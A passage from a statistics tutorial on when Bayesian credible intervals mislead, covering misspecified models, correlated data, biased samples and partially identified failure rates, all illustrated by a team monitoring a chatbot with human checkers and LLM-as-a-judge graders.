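where the average is over data from the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If the true rate is 5%, the divergence of the 6% candidate is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.06) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.94), or about 0.00094 with natural logarithms. Over 2,000 answers this adds up to 1.87, and e^1.87 is 6.5, the factor above. Over 20,000 answers the factor would be more than 100 million.

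With a misspecified model, every candidate has a positive divergence, but the differences between candidates still add up in the same way. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence, even if that candidate fits poorly. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* for a broad range of models, including some with infinitely many parameters. A narrow posterior is evidence that other settings of the same model fit worse, not that the model fits well.

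The least bad value may still be the one the team wants. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, show that for a large family of models, this value reproduces the true average of the quantities the model is built on. The binomial model of failure counts belongs to this family, so if the chatbot's failure rate varies around an average of 5%, the posterior concentrates around 5%.

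But the average is not always the right target. Suppose the team also tracks response times with a normal distribution, and 99% of replies take 2 seconds while 1% take a minute. The closest normal distribution has a mean of 2.58 seconds, which is longer than almost every customer waits. Jewson explains that the divergence reacts strongly to outliers because the penalty for an observation grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero.

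### The width the posterior gets wrong

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the posterior's shape as well as its location. Let θ* be the value with the smallest divergence, and θ̂ the estimate that makes the n observed data points most probable. The theorem uses the log-likelihood of a single observation, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, as a function of θ. V is the average curvature of this function at θ*, with the sign changed to make it positive. D is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. With plenty of data:

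posterior for θ ≈ Normal(θ̂, V⁻¹/n)

θ̂ over repeated samples ≈ Normal(θ*, V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n)

The first line gives the width of the credible interval, and the second gives how much the estimate actually varies. If the model is correct, D equals V, the two variances agree, and a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage, as in the first section. If the model is wrong, the two variances generally differ. Statisticians call V⁻¹DV⁻¹ the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

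Kleijn and van der Vaart consider an analyst who estimates an average from n observations, using a model that fixes the standard deviation of the data at 1 when it is really σ. The model's 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the estimate, but it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n to cover the true average 95% of the time. If σ is 2, the interval is too narrow and covers the true average only 67% of the time. If σ is one half, the interval is too wide and covers it 99.99% of the time.

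More data does not correct the interval, because n divides both its variance and the estimate's real variance, so the interval stays wrong by the same factor as it shrinks. More data also doesn't move θ* towards a better value. The team can't avoid the wider interval by finding a better estimate either. In *Bernstein*, a review of these results, Bochkina (2022) notes that the sandwich covariance is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of θ* can have when the true distribution is unknown.

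To test the effect, Hoff and Wakefield simulated data whose scatter grew with the size of the input, then fitted a straight line using a model that assumed constant scatter. With 500 observations, nominal 95% posterior intervals for the slope covered the true value only 68% of the time. The sandwich formula gives about 66% for the same set-up with unlimited data, so sample size explains only the small difference between the two figures.

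The theorem applies only if the closest value is unique and not at the edge of the possible range, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that never fails. Bochkina also describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a blend of several candidates that together fitted better than any one of them. And many teams calculate only an approximate posterior. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational bagging* that a popular fast method, which treats the parameters as independent, typically understates uncertainty, so the band can be too narrow even when the model is right.

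### A chatbot whose days differ

Suppose the team fits one constant rate to the earlier chatbot, which fails on 3% of answers on ordinary days and 7% on promotion days, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. The daily failure count then has a variance of about 25.4, which is 2.7 times the variance of 9.5 under the model. The failure rate varies between days with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which contributes 200² × 0.02² = 16 to the variance. In the theorem's terms, with a day as the unit of observation, V⁻¹ is 2.375 squared percentage points and the sandwich is 6.355.

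Using the wrong model increases false alarms. If the rate were a constant 5%, the count would fall outside the range of 4 to 16 on about 3% of days. For this chatbot it does so on about 19% of days, although nothing has broken. An alarm set to fire on exactly 5% of quiet days under the model would fire on about 23% of them, by a normal approximation. In the previous section, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate that caught 80% of changes had a precision of about 7%. With a false-alarm rate of 23%, its precision falls to about 2%.

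The credible interval for the average rate is also too narrow. After ten days, it extends about 1 point either side of the estimate, but 95% coverage would require about 1.6 points. Its actual coverage is about 77%. After 100 days, it extends 0.3 points when it should extend 0.5, and its coverage is still 77%.

Checking more answers each day makes the coverage worse. Extra answers reduce the chance variation within a day, so the interval narrows, but they do nothing about the variation between days, which the model ignores. The ratio of the true variance to the model's is

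1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers checked per day and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same day, here 0.02² / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.0084.

| Answers checked per day | True variance relative to the model's | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 200 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 800 | 7.7 | 52% |

A correlation between answers of less than 1% is enough to halve the credible band's coverage at 800 answers a day, though it is too small to notice in individual answers.

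The size of the error depends on what the team wants to know. If the company ran promotions every other day, the total over ten days would vary slightly less than the model predicts, because each period would contain five days with promotions and five without. The interval for the average would have about the right coverage, but the daily alarm would still fire on 19% of days.

### Answers that share a cause

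The same formula applies to any group of answers that tend to fail together. Suppose the checkers save time by reading five answers from each of 40 conversations instead of one answer from each of 200. If a chatbot that misunderstands a customer once is likely to do so again, the correlation between answers in the same conversation might be 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2 times what the model assumes, a ratio that survey statisticians call the design effect. The 200 answers contain about as much information as 91 independent ones, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 81% of the time.

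*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) extends the theorem to data that are dependent or come from different distributions, and reaches the same conclusion. It is motivated by cosmology, where researchers estimating how fast the universe is expanding have published error bars that do not overlap, and often replace a complicated model of their data with a simpler normal one. The paper proves that, in the models it studies, the simplified version still centres on the right value if it matches the true means and covariances. Its error bars can be too wide or too narrow. The paper leaves open whether the disagreement in cosmology comes from such errors or from real differences between the models, so the case is a reason to doubt the published error bars but does not prove that they are too narrow.

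Dependence can also make a band too wide. Suppose the chatbot team asks the chatbot the same 200 test questions every day instead of sampling new conversations. It almost never fails on 180 of them and fails half the time on the other 20. The average is again 10 failures a day, but the variance is 20 × 0.25 = 5, about half the binomial figure. The count would fall outside the range of 4 to 16 about once in 390 days, instead of once in 30.

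But the team also misses more faults. If an update made the chatbot fail on four more questions every time, the alarm at 17 failures would fire on 13% of days. An alarm at 15, which suits the true variance, would fire on 41% of days, and would give a false alarm on about one day in 50 when nothing was wrong.

### Curves that are too smooth

A band for a changing rate can also be wrong because its model assumes smoother changes than occur. Suppose the team fits a nearly flat curve over four weeks to the chatbot that fails on 4% of answers on weekdays and 7.5% at weekends. The 5,600 checked answers give a band of about 4.4% to 5.6%, which contains neither rate. If the team instead estimated each day from that day's 200 answers alone, the band would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate and jump around from day to day, but it would contain the true rate on about 95% of days.

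Statisticians have found this pattern in much more general models. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2015) summarises earlier work on estimating a whole curve from noisy data. If the prior assumes a rougher curve than the true one, credible sets usually have good coverage. If it assumes a smoother curve, they can be far too small and have zero coverage. This is because a smooth prior flattens real bumps, which shifts the centre of the band, while the width allows only for chance variation around the flattened curve.

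The obvious remedy is to estimate the smoothness from the data. Szabó and colleagues prove that the standard method gives good coverage for many curves but always fails for some. Those curves have little detail at the scales the data can resolve but more at slightly finer scales, so the method overestimates their smoothness and makes the band too narrow. Szabó and colleagues also show that such curves are rare in several senses, including being improbable under every prior they considered.

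In monitoring, a long quiet spell often comes before a fault. If a team uses three uneventful months to estimate how much a drifting rate moves each day, the estimate will probably be very small. The band will then be narrowest, and slowest to move, on the day the fault arrives.

Assuming a rougher curve than necessary is safer, but Szabó and colleagues note that it makes the estimate less accurate and that nobody knows the true smoothness in advance. *Asymptotic frentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) reports that the loss of accuracy can be small, since slightly under-smoothing can give good coverage with sets of nearly the best possible size. That result applies when the analyst knows roughly how smooth the true curve is.

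A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Its kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated, determines how smooth the curves are. Karvonen and Oates (*Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, 2026) argue against the Gaussian kernel, the default in the widely used packages GPy and scikit-learn. It produces curves so smooth that their values around any one point determine them everywhere else. Karvonen and Oates placed data in one corner of a square, covering a sixteenth of its area, and plotted the uncertainty across the rest. The uncertainty rose quickly away from the data with two rougher kernels from the Matérn family, but with the Gaussian kernel it stayed close to zero across a neighbouring region that contained no data.

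Estimating the kernel's length scale, which controls how far correlations reach, does not correct for a kernel that is too smooth. Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel as the default unless there is strong evidence for a smoother one. Their plots assume exact measurements, so the effect on noisy daily failure counts is probably weaker. But a monitor that forecasts tomorrow's rate always predicts beyond its data, where a band from an overly smooth model is least reliable.

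### A large sample of the wrong people

The causes discussed so far mostly affect the width of a band, or shift its centre because the model is too rigid. An unrepresentative sample shifts the centre directly, and collecting more data the same way then does harm because it narrows the band around the wrong value.

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 6%, but customers who get a bad answer sometimes close the window before the system saves the conversation. If failed answers are about 18% less likely than good ones to reach the checkers, the failure rate among checked answers is 5%. With 200 checked answers, the 95% credible interval is wide enough to contain the true rate about 93% of the time. With 2,000, it contains the true rate about half the time, and with 20,000, almost never.

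Two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States had this problem. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared them with the official count of first doses. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran one survey with Facebook, which collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. By May 2021 they overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The Facebook survey's 95% intervals were too small to see on the chart. A panel run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios had only about 1,000 responses a week, but its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 surveys.

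Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = correlation × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, and the correlation is between a person's vaccination status and whether the survey recorded their answer. For a sample of 250,000 out of 250 million adults, half of them vaccinated, a correlation of only 0.01 gives an error of 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people would have a typical error of the same size. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey estimated the national rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

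Household Pulse widened its intervals to allow for a design effect of 4.4 to 4.8 from weighting its respondents, but they still missed the official figure in almost every wave. Weighting also didn't correct the estimates. The Facebook survey did not adjust for education, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse adjusted for both education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high.

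In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an earlier version of the paper on behalf of the team that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination. Their main defence was that it was designed to detect changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and that a roughly constant bias does not hide a change. Within most states, the survey's vaccination estimates closely tracked the official figures over time. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. They also suggested that question wording might explain part of the difference from the Axios–Ipsos panel, though they had not tested this directly.

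The defence is partly right, but their own example shows a limit to it. They imagine two groups of equal size, one half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond as the other. The survey's figure is then always 1.2 times the truth, so it is 36% when 30% of people are vaccinated and 72% when 60% are. The survey overstates the rise by 6 points even though response behaviour never changes. It would still detect the rise, which was its purpose.

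The defence fails when the selection changes. In a blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), Bradley reported that from late July 2021 both surveys showed vaccination levelling off while the official count kept rising. The surveys and the official count agreed by late November only because the count had caught up with the surveys' flat estimates. Someone looking only at the surveys would have concluded that no one was getting a first dose any more.

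A chatbot monitor can detect a rise in failures if the bias in which answers get checked stays constant, but it can miss one if that bias changes. If failed answers are always 18% less likely to reach the checkers, a doubling of the true failure rate from 6% to 12% moves the rate among checked answers from 5% to about 10%. An alarm set from the reference period would work almost normally, although any published failure rate would be too low. But if a fault raised the true rate to 9% and also drove away more customers, so that failed answers became about half as likely as good ones to reach the checkers, the checked rate would stay at 5%. No analysis of the checked answers alone could detect the fault.

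### Whether a Bayesian needs coverage

A Bayesian might object that none of this is a failure, because a credible interval does not guarantee coverage. Jewson describes a modern version of this view, in which the posterior is the distribution for the parameter that best trades off fit to the data, measured by the log-likelihood, against closeness to the prior. That remains true when the model is wrong, so someone who accepts this criterion can still call the posterior valid.

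The argument supports the calculation, but operators also need to know how often the alarm will fire, because they have to investigate every alarm, whatever their view of probability. Under the constant-rate model, the range of 4 to 16 failures should produce about 12 false alarms a year. For the chatbot with promotions, it produces about 70.

A wrong model also misleads someone who ignores coverage and minimises expected cost. In the previous section, 20 failures raised the probability of a fault to 24%, above the team's 13% threshold for calling an engineer. If the chatbot has promotion days, 20 failures are not very unusual. A model that allowed for such days, without knowing whether today was one, would put the probability of a fault at about 0.6%, hardly more than before the team saw the count.

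The alarm at 20 would fire on about 3.5% of fault-free days instead of 0.27%. That would mean about 13 needless calls a year instead of one, at £300 each, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from half to about 7%.

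## When the data cannot settle the answer

The bands in the previous section misled because the model was wrong, but a band can also mislead under a correct model if many different failure rates would produce the same data. The chatbot team could have this problem if it tried to save money on checking.

So far, people have read 200 answers a day and made no mistakes. Suppose the company replaces them with a language model that flags answers that seem wrong or harmful, an arrangement called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model can read 100,000 answers cheaply, but it misses some failures and flags some good answers.

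### From flagged answers to failures

The checker's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false flags:

flagged share = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives

rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

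Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that grade other models, where evaluators usually report the raw share.

Suppose the checker flags 8% of 100,000 answers. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 97%, the failure rate is 0.05/0.77, or about 6.5%. The raw share overstates the rate here because false flags outnumber missed failures. If the failure rate were above about 13%, the raw share would understate it.

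But the team doesn't know the checker's error rates. Suppose the supplier can say only that sensitivity is between 60% and 95% and specificity is between 93% and 99%. The lowest possible failure rate is 0.01/0.88, or 1.1%, which assumes 95% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The highest is 0.07/0.59, or 11.9%, which assumes 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Every rate in between also fits the data.

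Sampling error contributes almost nothing to this range. With 100,000 answers, the team knows the flagged share to within about 0.2 percentage points. With ten million, it would know the share almost exactly, but the failure rate could still be anywhere from 1.1% to 11.9%. The Fisher information, a matrix that measures how tightly data constrain each unknown, shows why. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for this problem, which has three unknowns. The part that comes from unlabelled answers has rank one, so those answers determine only one combination of the three unknowns, the flagged share.

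Economists call a quantity partially identified if unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values and no further. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a way of working with such quantities: start from weak assumptions that people find credible, then add stronger ones and report how much each shrinks the set. For the chatbot, with 8% of answers flagged, that looks like this:

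| Assumption about the checker | Possible failure rates |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity at least 60%, specificity at least 93% | 1.1% to 13.3% |
| Sensitivity 60% to 95%, specificity 93% to 99% | 1.1% to 11.9% |
| Sensitivity exactly 80%, specificity 93% to 99% | 1.4% to 8.9% |
| Sensitivity 60% to 95%, specificity exactly 97% | 5.4% to 8.8% |
| Sensitivity exactly 80%, specificity exactly 97% | 6.5% |

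Specificity matters more because most answers are good, so a small error rate on good answers produces many false flags.

As with a biased sample, a change in the failure rate is easier to detect than its level. If the checker's error rates stay constant, the change in the failure rate equals the change in the flagged share divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That divisor lies between 0.53 and 0.94 here, so a rise in the flagged share from 8% to 10% means the failure rate rose by between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points.

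### How the prior fills the gap

A Bayesian analysis of the same data still produces a single interval. If the team gives the failure rate a flat prior and treats every sensitivity and specificity within the supplier's ranges as equally plausible, the 95% credible interval for the failure rate runs from 1.6% to 10.3%. This interval lies strictly inside the range of rates that fit the data, and it would stay there no matter how many more answers the checker read.

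Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove a general result of this kind. They separate what the data can determine, here the flagged share, from what the data cannot, here the failure rate. The posterior for the flagged share narrows as usual, but the data don't change the team's beliefs about the failure rate for any given flagged share. With plenty of data, the posterior for the failure rate is therefore its prior given the observed flagged share.

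In the simplest case, an unknown quantity lies in an interval of known length. Suppose human checkers find that 5% of answers are failures and can't decide about another 4%. The failure rate is then between 5% and 9%. If the team considers every rate in that range equally plausible, its 95% credible interval is 5.1% to 8.9%, which cuts off both ends. A 95% confidence interval has to allow for a true rate at either end, so it extends slightly beyond the range. With 100,000 answers, it would be about 4.9% to 9.1%.

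For the automated checker, the posterior is almost flat between 1.9% and 7.4% and falls on both sides, because only extreme combinations of sensitivity and specificity produce the outermost rates. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, describes a simpler case in which the posterior approaches the prior, cut off at the edges of the range of values consistent with the data.

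The shape of the posterior matters if someone has to make a decision. The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds 10% is about 3.7%, almost entirely because of the flat priors. An operator who sees that number next to "100,000 answers checked" could easily mistake it for a well-supported finding.

The posterior can also appear to contain information about the checker. In this example, a sensitivity of 60% is about 1.6 times as plausible as one of 95%, although nobody has compared any of the checker's verdicts with the truth. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains that data can shift beliefs about an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one. Here the flat prior on the failure rate creates the link, because it makes a weak checker more likely than a strong one to flag about 8% of answers.

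### How often such an interval is right

Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, shows that as more data are collected, a 95% credible interval for a partially identified quantity has coverage that approaches either 0% or 100% for any particular true parameter value. Averaged over the prior, coverage is still 95%, as it is for any 95% credible interval.

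Suppose the checker's sensitivity is 63%, its specificity is 98.8% and the chatbot's failure rate is 11%. The checker will flag 8% of answers, and the upper end of the credible interval will be near 10.3%, so the interval will miss the true rate almost every time the team repeats the exercise. The interval fails when either of the checker's error rates is close to its best value and the other is close to its worst. The team cannot tell from the flagged share whether this is the case. If the team recalculates the interval every day with the same checker, the interval will contain the true rate every day or miss it every day, rather than having a separate 95% chance of containing it each day.

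*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) nevertheless argues for the Bayesian interval, even for people who care about coverage, because the conventional alternative amounts to an extreme prior. A team that treats a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% as exact in the correction formula gets an interval of 6.3% to 6.7% for the failure rate. If specificity is really 95%, the rate is 4.0%, far outside that interval. A prior that spreads its probability over a range gives some protection against such errors.

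They add that coverage averaged over the prior is what matters to a group that studies many different problems, such as a company that runs many chatbots with different checkers. The prior doesn't need to be perfect. In a simulation of 500,000 studies in which the data did identify the answer, intervals from the correct prior were about half as long as confidence intervals, with the same coverage. Priors that were too spread out gave coverage of up to 97%, and one that was too concentrated gave 90%. A wrong prior does more harm when the data can't correct it, so a checker's prior should err on the wide side.

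Whether to trust the credible interval therefore depends on where the prior came from. If the company has audited the same checker on a dozen earlier chatbots, the spread of its error rates in those audits is evidence worth using. If someone chose flat priors for convenience, there is no basis for reporting an interval narrower than the full range.

The alternative is to report the whole region. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, construct a credible set for the region that requires no prior on the quantity inside it and has correct coverage in large samples. For the chatbot, allowing for sampling error in the flagged share widens the region to about 0.9% to 12.1%. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extend this to models with continuous background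 variables and show that the posterior probability of an empty region is a test of the model's assumptions. If the chatbot's checker flagged only 0.5% of answers, the region would be empty, because a specificity of at most 99% implies that the checker flags at least 1%.

The credible interval for the failure rate is narrow partly because it describes only that one unknown. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) finds that with flat priors, the highest-density credible set for all the unknowns together can have correct coverage. For the chatbot, that set contains every combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that would give a flagged share close to 8%, and its failure rates again span 0.9% to 12.1%. The team loses the ends of that range when it averages over sensitivity and specificity to get an interval for the failure rate alone.

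Moon and Schorfheide (2012) recommend reporting the region, the prior within it and the credible interval together. A monitoring chart could show the region as a pale band from 1.1% to 11.9%, with the credible interval as a darker band inside it from 1.6% to 10.3%. Readers can then see that the darker band is only slightly narrower and ask what justifies the difference.

### What human labels buy

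The team can narrow the region by comparing the checker's verdicts with people's. If the checker flags 6 of 200 answers that people know to be good, those results alone put specificity between about 93.6% and 98.6%, hardly narrower than the supplier's range. Combined with the flat priors, they change the credible interval for the failure rate from 1.6%–10.3% to about 2.6%–9.9%. Even with unlimited known-good answers, the failure rate could still lie anywhere in the table's range of 5.4% to 8.8%. Narrowing it further requires known failures. If specificity were exactly 97% and the checker caught 160 of 200 known failures, the failure rate would lie between about 6.1% and 7.1%.

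Lee and colleagues derive the best ratio of known-good answers to known failures in the labelled set, which depends on how much each error rate adds to the final uncertainty. With the chatbot's figures, the best ratio is about six to one.

A random sample of answers that people label is often more useful than a collection of known cases, since it also measures the failure rate directly. Prediction-powered inference starts from the flagged share among all the answers, then corrects it by the average difference between the checker's verdicts and people's verdicts in the labelled sample. A tuned version gives the checker less weight if its verdicts are poor. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Applying their formulas to the chatbot, with 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and 100,000 unlabelled ones, gives these approximate margins around a failure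 rate of 6.5%:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±3.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 |

The classical correction is no better than ignoring the checker, because it has to estimate sensitivity from only about 13 failures. The tuned method is about as precise as having people label 390 answers.

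The ranking can reverse after a change, which is when a monitor matters most. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 6.5% to 13% after the team has collected its labels, while the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The share the checker flags rises to 13%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct failure rate of 13%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 11.5%, and the tuned version gives only 9.7%, because both correct for the checker's errors at the old failure rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

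The correction's advantage depends on the checker having the same error rates on new answers as on old ones. If a software update changed the style of the chatbot's answers and the checker's specificity fell from 97% to 93%, the corrected estimate would rise to 11.4% even though the true failure rate stayed at 6.5%. Both methods still need fresh labels after each release.

### A confident comparison with the wrong sign

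Language models that judge other models can make errors of this kind. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of estimating a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's. A monitoring team does the same when it uses labels from an old release to correct the judge's results for a new one.

The key quantity is Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and it is the same whether "positive" means a good answer or a failure. The correction formula divides by J, so it multiplies any error in the judge's estimated error rates by 1/J. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points at the chatbot checker's J of 0.77 and ten points at a J of 0.1.

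Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. When the judge graded one model slightly better than the other, with a difference in J of 0.05, correcting both models with the same error rates produced intervals that contained the true difference less often than the nominal 95%, even for moderately good judges. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest difference in J, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the truth less often. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, kept coverage close to 95% throughout, though Fiedler notes that the simulated conditions suited this method.

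The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Fiedler then had another language model, Mistral Large, judge both models' reasoning with the final answer removed, and estimated the lead from its verdicts:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
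|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two intervals lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which made Gemma look worse. The shared correction then nearly tripled that false gap by dividing it by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to use because Gemma's J was only 0.09. Even the best method overestimated the lead.

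Fiedler suggests estimating J for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting any correction. These checks gave a clear warning for biology but not for mathematics, where the judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were practically tied in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Passing the checks is therefore weak reassurance when the true difference between the models is small.

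Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been reasonable. It assessed whether the reasoning implied the correct answer, while the benchmark scored only the answer, so the judge would be marked wrong for rejecting poor reasoning that reached the right answer. The study shows that the wrong sign can occur with real judges, but it covered only four subjects and two small models, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

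### Why more judges do not replace people

If the results from one checker are not enough to determine the failure rate, the team might add a second. For each answer, both checkers flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The frequencies of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so the data contain only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the failure rate, and a sensitivity and specificity for each checker. This assumes that the checkers make their errors independently; otherwise there are more unknowns.

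Suppose both flag 5% of answers, each alone flags a further 3%, and neither flags the remaining 89%. If the two checkers have the same error rates, each of these explanations fits the frequencies exactly:

| Failure rate | Sensitivity of each checker | Specificity of each checker |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 7.6% | 81% | 98% |
| 5.4% | 95% | 97% |

High agreement between checkers doesn't favour any of the three. The second checker helps only if the team already knows something about its errors. Suppose it flags 12% of answers, and the team knows that its sensitivity is 80% to 95% and its specificity 90% to 96%. From those figures alone, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 10.5%. The team can discard any rate outside this range or outside the first checker's range.

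Three checkers can produce eight patterns of results, which give seven independent frequencies, one for each of the seven unknowns. If errors are independent and the checkers are better than chance, the team can solve for the failure rate without any human labels.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can't be tested with only three checkers. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and each of three checkers independently catches 80% of failures, but all three wrongly flag the same 3% of good answers, perhaps because they all mistake polite refusals for failures. A model that assumes independence counts these shared mistakes as failures. It fits the eight frequencies exactly, but it estimates a failure rate of 7.6%, a catch rate of 89% for each checker, and almost no false flags. With 100,000 answers, the margin of error on the 7.6% would be about 0.2 percentage points.

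If the checkers' errors can be dependent, there are more unknowns than three checkers' verdicts can determine. The most general version has 15 unknowns and still only seven frequencies to estimate them from. Language models seem likely to share errors because their developers train them on similar text. Fiedler's biology results are consistent with this. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 97.5% of Qwen's, nearly the same pattern as Mistral Large. People have to label at least some answers to find out whether the judges make the same mistakes.

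### Drift or noise

The same difficulty arises in a milder form when the team tries to estimate how fast the failure rate drifts. Suppose people again check 200 answers a day, and the team fits the local-level model to 30 days of data to estimate the size of the model's small random daily steps.

If there is no drift, the 95% band for the rate after 30 days extends about 0.55 points either side of the estimate. If the rate drifts in daily steps of 0.25 points, as assumed earlier, the band extends about 1.2 points. For the rate two weeks later, the band still extends 0.55 points without drift, but 2.2 points with it.

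With thirty days of data, we can hardly distinguish a drifting rate from a constant one, because drift shows up mainly in slow movements and a month contains few of them. We can split 30 daily values into 29 waves of different speeds, from a single swing over the whole month to changes between one day and the next. Drift in steps of 0.25 points multiplies the variance of the slowest wave by 3.4 and of the second slowest by 1.6, and has little effect on the others. Almost all the evidence about drift therefore comes from the sizes of those two waves. A typical record is about twice as probable under the true model as under the false one if the rate is drifting, and about 1.4 times as probable if it is constant.

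Software that picks the best-fitting step doesn't resolve this. If the rate really drifts by 0.25 points a day, the best-fitting step is exactly zero in about a third of 30-day records. The software then draws the narrow band, which contains the current rate only about half the time. If there is no drift, the best-fitting step is above zero in about a third of records, and the band is wider than necessary.

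These figures apply to slow drift. If the daily steps were as large as the noise, about 1.5 points, the failure rate would typically move by about eight points in a month, which would be easy to detect.

Unlike with a flagged share, a longer record eventually settles the question. Statisticians call such a quantity weakly identified, because the data constrain it but too little to outweigh the prior at the sample sizes the team has. After 90 days without drift, the data would typically favour the constant model by a factor of about nine. Checking more answers each day also helps, but less efficiently. Reading 800 answers a day for 30 days separates the two models about as well as reading 200 a day for 60 days, but requires reading twice as many answers.

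Neither helps a team that has to set an alarm now. The team can base its prior for the step on how much similar systems have drifted, then check how far the band moves when the prior changes, as a later section describes. Without that information, it can draw both bands. The band that allows for drift is safer for claiming that the failure rate is still acceptable, because the narrower band depends on an assumption that 30 days of data can't support.

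## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks without labels

Every method so far needs people or an automated checker to label answers as good or bad. Some monitors work without labels by tracking how uncertain a neural network is about its predictions and treating a rise in uncertainty as a sign that the network is making more mistakes.

Suppose the chatbot team uses its 2,000 checked answers to train a small network that classifies new answers as acceptable or failures, then stops the daily checks. As with the language-model judges in the previous section, nobody measures this network's error rates on new answers. The network gives only one probability of failure for each answer, so the team needs several predictions for the same answer to estimate parameter uncertainty.

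### Two ways to get a spread of predictions

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks usually make similar predictions on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The entropy formula from earlier turns their disagreement into an estimate of parameter uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

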